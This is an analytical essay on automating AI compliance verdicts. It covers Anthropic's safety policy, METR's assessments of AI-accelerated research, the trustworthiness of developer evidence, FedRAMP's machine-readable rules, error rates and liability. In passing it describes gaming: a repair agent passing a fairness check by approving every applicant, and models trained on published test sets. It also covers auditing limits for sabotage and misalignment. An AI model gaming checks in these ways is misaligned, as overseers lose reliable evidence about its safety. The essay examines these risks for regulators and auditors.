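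Anthropic's experience partly supports this. Its first policy required a sixfold safety buffer in evaluations to allow for further growth in a model's scale, but the company later admitted that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. It also found that testing every three months led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones. An automated checker enforcing those rules would have required a buffer that nobody could reliably calculate and encouraged hasty testing.

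Somebody has to judge whether a developer has met a principle, and a company that wrote the principle itself is unlikely to judge strictly. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and thinks third parties should ideally decide whose arguments are adequate. Under its current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. In some cases the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

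Anthropic's roadmap compromises by setting goals that are specific and dated but not binding. One goal recorded in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic marked the goal complete on 6 October 2026, and software can confirm that this was before the deadline. But the test was a report on whether Anthropic's findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the outsiders', and Anthropic made that comparison itself.

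Principles seem better suited to deciding what is safe enough, because knowledge about that changes quickly. Rules work better for the surrounding procedure, such as who decides, by what date, and what they must publish. For a commitment that depends on whether a new model is "significantly more capable", a program could require a dated decision from a named person, with reasons, before the model is released. An outside reviewer would still have to judge whether the decision was right.

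## Can a checker trust the evidence that developers supply?

A checker can apply a perfectly encoded rule and still give the wrong verdict, because most of its facts come from the company it is checking. The facts don't even have to be false. Suppose a developer has promised to release a model only if its safeguards pass a red-teaming test, and the safeguards are so weak that they pass one run in five. If the developer runs the test five times and submits the best result, its chance of having a pass to submit is:

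1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The program receives a genuine result and applies the right rule, but two times out of three it clears a model whose safeguards usually fail. It could catch this only if it also received a record of the other four runs.

### Four sources of evidence

| Source | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The developer made the statement | Whether the statement is true |
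| Record that software generates during development | The logging software recorded an event | Whether the logging covered everything that mattered |
| Signed or hashed record | The file hasn't changed since somebody signed or hashed it | Whether the file was complete and honest at that time |
| Independent inspection | The inspector saw certain things | What the developer didn't show |

Self-reports can be wrong even when nobody intends to mislead. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used a staff survey as evidence that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Software could have prevented that error by storing "no answer" separately from "no". But METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about risk, and software could not fix those problems. METR still agreed that the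 risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model.

Automatic logging keeps developers from misremembering or embellishing a result, but they still decide what to log and can run a test on a machine without logging.

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single character produces a different code, so anyone who has the original hash can detect later edits. A digital signature also shows whose key signed the file. Neither shows what happened before the file was hashed or signed. A developer who ran a test five times could delete four of the logs and hash the fifth, and the hash would still match.

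Including the hash of the previous log in each new one makes deletion harder to hide, because removing a log from the middle breaks the chain. But a developer could select its favourite runs first and then build an unbroken chain from them. An outsider therefore needs to receive each hash as soon as the software creates it, and should preferably also receive a list of planned tests before any of them run.

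### Machine-readable safety claims

The Composable Assurance Framework (CAF), which Zhao proposes in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, attaches claims about safety to the exact model, dataset or tool they describe. Each claim, called a Formal Safety Assertion, has six fields. Zhao's example concerns an image classifier:

```
property:     robustness to adversarial attack
description:  a plain-language explanation for human readers
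metric:       accuracy under a standard attack
value:        0.85
evidence:     hash of the model + address of the test log
context:      model type, image dataset, software version
```

If the developer retrains the model, its hash changes and no longer matches the old claim, so a checker can easily spot that the claim is stale. But the example hashes only the model and identifies the log by its address, so someone could replace the log without breaking the match. Hashing the log as well would let a checker detect the replacement.

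CAF also has rules for combining claims. When a developer trains a model on a dataset, for instance, a yes-or-no claim that the dataset contains no personal data becomes a measured score for how well the model resists attempts to extract what it memorised. When two models vote on an answer, Zhao suggests using the lower of their robustness scores as a conservative estimate, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would give 0.6.

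That estimate isn't always conservative. The first model fails on 20% of cases and the second on 40%. If they fail on different cases, both are right only 40% of the time, and the pair could score as low as 0.4 if it picked the wrong answer whenever the models disagreed. Finding the actual score would require testing the combined system.

A release gate then compares the claims with a policy and blocks any system that doesn't meet it. Zhao's prototype did this for a chatbot that looks up documents before answering. In one example policy, the system counts as "truthful" if its data is certified as accurate and it retrieves the right documents often enough. A chatbot could meet both conditions and still misquote the documents. The gate would then pass a system that tells users false things, even though the evidence was authentic and the policy was applied correctly.

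### Keeping the evidence current

Evidence also goes out of date. The European standards body ETSI addresses this with continuous auditing in its technical specification TS 104 008. An organisation translates broad requirements into things software can measure. Software then collects those measurements and repeats the assessment over time, so a certificate need not depend on what an auditor found on one visit.

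Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding about a frontier developer can become misleading within days or weeks. They argue that every finding should therefore state the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them fails. They would monitor fast-changing things such as a model's behaviour automatically, carry out a fresh review after each major release or incident, and occasionally assess slow-changing things such as safety culture in more depth.

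Continuous auditing makes evidence more current but not more complete. If a developer connects its public models to the auditing software but leaves out a more powerful model that only its staff use, the software will report no problems every hour.

### How much access does a claim need?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

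| Level | What the auditor relies on | A claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mostly about one system | This model resisted 92% of attacks in the auditor's test |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer company statements, and a view of the company as a whole | The company followed its own procedure before release |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across more of the company's systems and processes | No model in internal use skipped the required tests |
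| AAL-4 | Enough access to rule out significant deception | The company hid nothing that would change the verdict |

AAL-1 describes the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Nobody can currently certify that a frontier developer has not deceived its auditor. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. Automated verdicts have the same weakness, so a checker should report "compliant, assuming the developer supplied every test result" rather than just "compliant".

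### The acceleration threshold

In autumn 2026, Anthropic, METR and the public had very different evidence about whether Anthropic had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, and automation is a plausible reason for much of the increase. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic compares the new pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with its fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. The trend must also seem likely to bring further acceleration.

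The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

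The public statement was true, because 1.97 is less than 2. A program comparing the statement with that indicator would have passed it. METR thought the statement understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

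METR also made its own estimate. From mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and let it interview about 15 employees. METR (2026) concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relied partly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Brinsa and Lorica (2026) report in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure depends heavily on how the analysis handles those scores.

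| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | Has it doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 | No |
| The same index, with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | Depends on the assumption |
| The index with other companies' models included | 1.4 | No |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it | Too close to call |

The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that a single jump in capability, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the data from public models alone. Adding recent internal models made that explanation much less plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outsider using only public data could therefore miss the acceleration without making any factual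 mistakes.

METR's comparison period also differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger. If Anthropic's fastest earlier stretch was 20% faster than METR's baseline, progress at twice the baseline would be only 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67 times as fast as that stretch, well short of the threshold.

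In informal Slack polls, staff gave a much higher number, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it is compatible with a doubling in the pace of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, for ninefold growth overall. Doubling the pace means growing 81-fold in a year. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is normally three years' progress. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to algorithmic progress, so tripling its pace with the same computing power requires 3² = 9 times as much labour. If a program entered the staff's 12 in a "speed-up" field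 meant for the overall pace of progress, it would overstate that pace about sixfold.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had done so, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, the company had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. A program that treated the model's documentation as the company's overall position would have given the wrong answer.

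### What could software have settled?

| Question | What software could do |
|---|---|
| Has Anthropic said it met the threshold? | Find the statement and list what changed between versions of the prospectus |
| Was the August statement true? | Confirm that 1.97 is less than 2, if it had the private report |
| How fast did benchmark scores rise? | Calculate a figure, once people choose the models and assumptions |
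| Did AI cause the speed-up? | Very little |
| Is Anthropic's expectation reasonable? | Nothing, without the forecasts |

Tracking the prospectus with software would have been useful, because software can flag edits within minutes and Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom. In the original version of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the November amendment, a week later, the company added that this had already occurred and removed a sentence saying that no current model exceeded the threshold.

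The cause of the acceleration is much harder to establish. METR estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of it by October, but called the estimate subjective, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus. METR was confident only that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

Because the rule uses the word "expect", part of it depends on what Anthropic believes will happen. Anthropic's statement is strong evidence that it expects a doubling, and a self-report is about the best evidence available for this part. But if the company had not disclosed its expectation, no outside program could have found it. Including expectations in the threshold still makes sense, because benchmarks confirm an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. However, outsiders can't check the forecasts, some of which Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

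A program also could not safely infer what the decision led to. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. If a checker recorded the threshold as the trigger for the pause, that entry would be a guess based on the dates.

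### What assessors may see and publish

Anthropic gave METR different terms for different pieces of work, and OpenAI announced terms of its own in November.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the August report's section on misalignment (20 October) | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| METR's acceleration assessment (5 November) | Internal data and staff interviews; Anthropic could decline requests | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
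| METR team inside Anthropic (announced 15 October) | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors (announced mid-November) | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

OpenAI's assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Besides METR, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture.

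Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing from their review, although the terms included a veto. METR saw far more in the acceleration assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The greater access probably led to more redaction, since an assessor who sees more secrets has more to leave out. Deeper access can therefore make a verdict more reliable but harder for anyone else to check.

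Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers accelerate. That is a serious safety concern as well as a commercial one, though outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material it applies to. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

METR has the right to disclose when a conclusion depends on redacted evidence, and a machine-readable format could easily record such disclosures. For example, an OSCAL results file could mark whether each finding rests on public evidence, evidence that only the assessor saw, or the developer's word. Readers could then filter out findings that rest on the developer's word alone.

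METR had good access but still depended on what Anthropic provided. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it worked from the company's scores. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each let METR use their most capable internal models earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Running a model is a more direct way to check a score, but it shows little about how quickly a company's research is progressing.

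Assessors also need to be independent and secure. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that needs a company's future cooperation has some reason to stay on good terms with it. Giving an outside assessor deep access also creates another target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its public-model account in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information.

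### Training towards a known check

Even an honest, complete record can be misleading if the developer knew the test in advance. Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse at least 90% of harmful requests, and the standard publishes the 200 requests used to test it. A developer could train the model on those 200 until it refused 95% of them, and the model would pass even if it refused only 60% of new harmful requests. This can also happen by accident, because published test questions can easily end up in training data.

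Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks. She also doubts that companies' claims about loss of control are standardised enough for anyone to verify them cleanly. A format such as CAF's could standardise how developers state these claims, but the measurements behind them would be just as uncertain.

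Machine-readable standards make this kind of gaming easier because developers can see exactly what the program will measure. Keeping everything secret would be worse, since companies would not know what the rule required. A reasonable compromise is to publish the metric, the threshold and the method for choosing test cases, but let the assessor keep the cases themselves private. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to set their own metrics and criteria and protect those measures from gaming. The assessor can also compare results on published and private cases. With 200 requests in each set, a gap of 35 percentage points would be far too large to blame on chance.

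If the assessor sends private test cases to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them. The assessor therefore needs either a secure place to run the model or a steady supply of new cases.

A developer could also pass the test with one model and release another. An assessor who can hash both the tested model and the one customers use can catch this by comparing the hashes. The comparison must also include the filters and instructions around the model, because a developer can weaken those without changing the model.

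## Should regulators rely on automated verdicts?

A regulator can treat an automated verdict as a reason to ask questions, or let it trigger a fine without human review. Supporters of automation mostly argue that it is faster and cheaper. Critics worry that programmers will settle legal disputes in advance when they write the code.

### The case for automation

Marino and Lane argue that even with an unlimited budget, people doing manual compliance couldn't keep up with systems that may soon contain hundreds of AI agents. Software that checks continuously could catch a violation as soon as it occurs, often before it does any harm.

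They would automate the repairs too. A program they call the Mechanic uses the Inspector's diagnosis to edit the data, code or model, then the Inspector checks the system again, and this repeats until the system passes. They want the repaired version to be ready for use without a person testing it, because waiting for a person would slow the process.

The speed of automated checks is a good reason for developers to monitor their systems continuously, but it doesn't follow that the law should treat the results as final. A loop that stops the first time a system passes will stop even if that pass is a mistake. For example, a Mechanic that had to close a gender gap in a bank's credit model could do it by approving every applicant.

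O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) begin their argument in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* with cost, citing California's estimate that initial compliance with its 2018 consumer privacy law would cost about $55 billion. As AI agents take over more compliance work, the cost of meeting a given rule should fall, so a rule that costs too much today may be worth imposing later. O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree with each other about how strictly to regulate AI, and they offer this as a way to ease the trade-off between regulation and its cost.

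They don't expect every task to become cheap.

| Task | Could AI agents make it much cheaper? |
|---|---|
| Running safety evaluations and automated red-teaming | Yes |
| Following changes in the law, filing reports, training staff | Yes |
| Guarding a data centre | No, because it is physical work |
| Red-teaming by people | No, because human input is the purpose |
| Waiting six months before distributing a model's weights | No, because the delay itself is the cost |

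Compliance work can be cheap without being good. For example, an AI agent could write a transparency report for a few dollars even if the report were false.

### Waiting until compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier's main proposal is the automatability trigger. A legislature would pass a law now, but the law would take effect only once software could do most of the compliance work.

Their example is a ban on exporting certain AI models without authorisation. It covers models that would make it much easier or cheaper for somebody without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. At present, experts have to test for this largely by hand, which a small company may not be able to afford. The ban would start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test met these conditions:

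- it wrongly flags no more than 1% of the models outside the ban
- it misses no more than 1% of the models the ban covers
- every affected company can buy it on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model
- it produces a summary that a person can easily review

The figures are placeholders, but a trigger has the advantage of limiting compliance costs for everyone. Laws that apply only above a certain amount of training compute, such as SB 53, instead confine those costs to companies that can probably bear them. With a trigger, anyone who builds the compliance software would also have a market for it.

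The accuracy conditions would be very hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the Secretary would need to see it identify about 300 of them without a miss. A test that misses 1% would still pass that trial about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Nobody has 300 separately developed models that are known to help novices make pathogens. The Secretary has some discretion to accept weaker evidence, but then the 1% limit would mean little.

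O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous models could arrive before the software does, leaving the law dormant when the public needs it. They also warn that a malicious developer could use the test's output as a training signal to build a more dangerous model. A fallback start date would at least limit the delay. The EU set fixed start dates for its high-risk duties when it postponed them because standards and guidance weren't ready.

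### What encoding does to a legal dispute

A court normally decides what a legal term means after hearing the facts of a case, but a programmer has to decide beforehand. If California released official software that started SB 53's 15-day clock at the first alert, its programmer would have settled what "discovering" means for every future incident, even one where the alert was among hundreds that day.

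Diver, whose study is part of COHUBICOL, a European research project on computational law, thinks this gives too much power to the people who write the rules. They would choose the interpretation, how the software applies it and what recourse exists when something goes wrong. Authoritative interpretation of the law is supposed to be the courts' job. A court ruling wouldn't entirely fix the problem, because a programmer, probably working for the government, would have to interpret the judgment to update the code. Until then, the software would keep applying the interpretation the court had rejected.

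Encoded interpretations can also be difficult to challenge. One of Diver's examples is Universal Credit, a digitised British welfare benefit. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, found that the system's version of the rules differed from the legislation. The design also prevented staff from using workarounds, such as letting somebody claim early when that would be fair. The charity thought careful design could have avoided some of these problems.

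The comparison only partly fits AI developers. A frontier company has lawyers and programmers who can scrutinize an encoding, although a start-up that sells CV-screening software may not. Wrong passes are a bigger problem, because a developer will complain about an unfair "non-compliant" verdict but has no reason to complain about an undeserved "compliant" one. The people the rule protects, such as job applicants, may never learn that there was a verdict.

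### Keeping an encoded rule open to challenge

Many people who work on Rules as Code accept much of this criticism and suggest safeguards. The simplest is to publish the encoding so that outsiders can find its mistakes. Catala, a programming language originally designed for French fiscal law, places the code beside the legal text it encodes. A lawyer and a programmer write the code together.

Another safeguard is to keep the legal text authoritative, so that a court can overrule the code. Diver goes further and would never give an encoding legal effect. Diver also suggests that code should perhaps look less like ordinary English, because a readable version can mislead people into treating it as the law. That seems a serious drawback, because far fewer people could then check the code. Showing the legal text beside the code would reduce the same risk.

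An appeal should go to a person who can overrule the verdict and have the encoded rule corrected for everyone else. Because developers won't appeal wrong passes, the regulator also needs to hear complaints from outsiders and re-examine some passes itself.

Software can also apply several readings of a rule at once. If a developer's alert came on 3 March and its formal finding on 9 March, a report filed on 30 March would be late under either reading of "discovering", so the software could flag it without choosing between them. It should return "undetermined" only when the readings give different results.

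These safeguards work best if a person reads the verdict before the regulator acts on it. If the penalty comes first, the developer has to bring a legal challenge to have anyone consider its reading of the rule.

### FedRAMP's experience

FedRAMP, the US programme for authorising cloud services, has tried for a decade to replace written security plans with data that software can process. It and NIST began developing OSCAL, a format for such data, in 2016, according to FedRAMP's early-2026 proposal for machine-readable packages. Written plans were already hard to assess in 1990, when NIST reviewed those of federal agencies and couldn't tell whether they were genuine planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement".

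Companies showed little interest in the new format, OSCAL. FedRAMP processed more than 100 authorisations in 2025 under Rev5, its older and mostly document-based process, and none of the submissions used OSCAL. No formal participant in the first pilot of 20x, a newer process built around automated checks, used it either.

The firmest OSCAL deadline applied to government agencies. In a July 2024 memo reproduced by FedRAMP, the White House gave agencies until 25 July 2026 to make sure their compliance tools could read and produce OSCAL or a successor format. It accepted that agencies might still rely on ordinary documents to some extent. MeriTalk reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs was the first agency to submit a security plan in OSCAL, well before the deadline. By May 2026, the draft rule in FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) required agencies' tools to handle both OSCAL and JSON,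 a general-purpose data format.

FedRAMP then tried to compel the companies.

| Date | What FedRAMP did |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Proposed that new Rev5 applications be machine-readable from 30 September 2026, in OSCAL or another approved format, and that existing services that failed to convert lose their certification a year later |
| March 2026 | Limited the full requirement to the most sensitive class of Rev5 services and moved the planned deadlines to 2027 |
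| June 2026 | Published final rules and opened 20x beyond the pilots |
| 1 January 2027 | Will make the new rules mandatory for everybody |
| 11 June 2027 | Will stop accepting new Rev5 applications |

The retreat in March followed a public consultation. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) reports that a significant majority of comments raised deep concerns about converting material that companies had spent years preparing by hand. Nearly all commenters wanted more time. FedRAMP declined to build conversion software itself, saying that doing so would take several years and at least three to five times its budget. An AI regulator that publishes machine-readable rules should expect the same request.

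With 20x, FedRAMP has largely moved on from OSCAL. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced the final rules and links to a JSON version. The rules are now much easier to process. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that they used to be scattered across long guidance documents and FAQs, but each rule now has defined terms and criteria for when it applies.

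Even so, the new rules contained a mistake at launch. One day later, FedRAMP removed a stray mention of "Class B" from a rule that applies to every class, according to its public change log (FedRAMP, 2026). Software that read the first version literally might have applied the rule too narrowly. Because the log is public, anyone who had encoded the rule could find and fix the error.

The 20x process requires a lot of automation, but FedRAMP doesn't certify companies on automated results alone. It groups its requirements around "Key Security Indicators", such as restricting network traffic. FedRAMP requires at least two automated checks per indicator for Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level, and at least four for Class D, the highest. Companies in Classes B to D must also have an independent assessment every year.

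FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) tells assessors to examine the security measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots. If a company says its firewall blocks certain traffic, the assessor must confirm that the firewall is set up to block it and that the traffic is actually blocked. Assessors should also question the company's experts and do their own research. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) then requires the company to publish more than a pass mark. The company must explain, in both JSON and a human-readable form, how it follows each rule, or why it doesn't and what risk that creates for customers.

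In November 2026, Perplexity became the first company to get a Class C certification through the full FedRAMP 20x process (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). Perplexity is an AI company, but FedRAMP assesses the security of cloud services, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

FedRAMP is a limited precedent for AI because software can read a firewall's settings directly, but no settings file shows a model's willingness to deceive. FedRAMP also has leverage over companies that want to sell to the government, yet it still had to relax its deadlines. Its experience is encouraging for automated evidence collection backed by human assessors, but offers much less support for leaving the verdict to software.

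FedRAMP was also wary of AI-generated evidence. Its early-2026 proposal encouraged companies to replace written descriptions with data taken directly from their systems, and specified that generative AI output does not count. Under that approach, O'Keefe and Frazier's AI agents could still write the reports but couldn't supply the underlying facts.

### How often is a flag right?

Suppose 100 developers are subject to a rule and 10 of them are in breach. A checker catches 80% of the breaches and wrongly flags 10% of the compliant developers.

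| | In breach | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Cleared | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

More than half of the flags are wrong, because compliant developers, who can be flagged by mistake, far outnumber noncompliant ones. The checker gives the right answer for 89 of the 100 developers, while a program that cleared all of them would be right for about 90.

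The checker is still useful to an inspector. An inspector who visited the 17 flagged developers would find 8 breaches, compared with fewer than two on average among 17 chosen at random.

Flags become less reliable as breaches become rarer. With only 2 developers in breach, about one flag in seven would be right. If one model in 1,000 were dangerous, even a test that met O'Keefe and Frazier's 1% limits would raise about ten false alarms for each true one. That would be acceptable if experts then examined the eleven flagged models, but not if the law banned all of them from export.

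Error rates may also rise once money depends on the verdict, because developers then have a reason to learn what the checker misses. If the share of breaches it catches fell from 80% to 40%, it would miss 6 in every 10 breaches instead of 2. Regulators therefore can't assume that a checker will work as well for granting legal protection as it did for internal warnings.

### Four uses of a verdict

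The accuracy a regulator needs depends on what happens after the verdict. The table applies the first example, with nine false alarms and two missed breaches, to four possible uses.

| Use | Cost of the nine false alarms | Cost of the two missed breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Internal warning | Staff spend time checking things that were fine | The breaches continue, as they might have without the software |
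| Triage for inspectors | Nine compliant developers go through an inspection | Two developers in breach avoid one |
| Presumption of compliance | Nine compliant developers have to prove their compliance another way | Two developers in breach gain legal protection until somebody disproves the verdict |
| Automatic penalty or clearance | Nine compliant developers pay for breaches they didn't commit | Two developers in breach receive official clearance |

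Companies risk little by using automated warnings now, provided their staff keep looking for problems the software misses. They can set the software to flag too much, since a false alarm takes only some time to check.

Triage is also reasonable today, but inspectors should visit some cleared developers too. If they picked 10 of the 83 cleared developers at random, they would have only a 23% chance of finding at least one of the two that are in breach. But over several years the results would show how often the checker wrongly clears a developer, and the regulator has few other ways to find out.

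A presumption of compliance needs much stronger evidence. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest several rewards for companies that properly use an approved compliance tool. The mildest is less frequent or less invasive inspections. Another is a rebuttable presumption of compliance, which the regulator could overturn with contrary evidence. The most generous would treat proper use of the tool as conclusive proof of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits. In the example, anyone harmed by one of the two missed breaches could then lose a negligence claim because of a software error.

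They would deny these benefits to companies that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information, or knowingly manipulated it. They also say regulators must be confident that the tool achieves the intended safety results in practice. For most of the AI Act's requirements, nobody can yet show that. A rebuttable presumption could make sense sooner for a narrow, precise clause, if lawyers have tested the encoding and an independent assessor has inspected the evidence. It shouldn't extend to the rest of the law, because proof that a company keeps its logs for long enough, for example, doesn't show that its model is accurate.

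Automatic penalties are the hardest use of automated verdicts to defend. If each of the nine wrongly flagged developers faced one violation at SB 53's maximum of $1 million, they could pay up to $9 million in total despite having complied. A small automatic fee might be acceptable when a developer misses a filing date it agreed to in advance, because the regulator's records would show whether the document arrived. The developer should still be able to appeal, for example if the filing website was down. Automatic clearance is riskier than it looks, because the developer won't challenge a mistaken clearance and the regulator has stopped looking.

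### Who is liable when the encoding is wrong?

Under FedRAMP's rules, a cloud provider remains accountable for the accuracy and completeness of everything in its certification package, including material supplied by an assessor, adviser or outside tool. The same principle makes sense for AI developers, who could otherwise escape penalties by choosing bad software. If a developer buys a checker that miscalculates a deadline, the developer should still answer to the regulator for the late report, and can then try to recover its losses from the vendor under their contract.

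SB 53's good-faith exception might protect a developer whose checker led it to publish a false statement about catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't excuse a late report.

Treating errors in an official encoding the same way would be unfair. FedRAMP's rule covers the information a company submits, not mistakes in FedRAMP's own version of the rules. Diver points out that even a wrong date in a law's metadata can have serious legal consequences, and suggests that governments may need new liability rules for such errors.

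A sensible rule would make developers responsible for the facts they enter and regulators responsible for the encodings they publish or approve. Suppose California's official software counted the reporting deadline from the end of an investigation, and a court later ruled that the deadline runs from the first alert. A developer that had entered its dates honestly and relied on the software shouldn't be fined for its late report, but it should have to follow the court's reading from then on. The state would also have to recheck its earlier verdicts under the corrected rule, which it could do only if it had kept the facts and code version behind each one.
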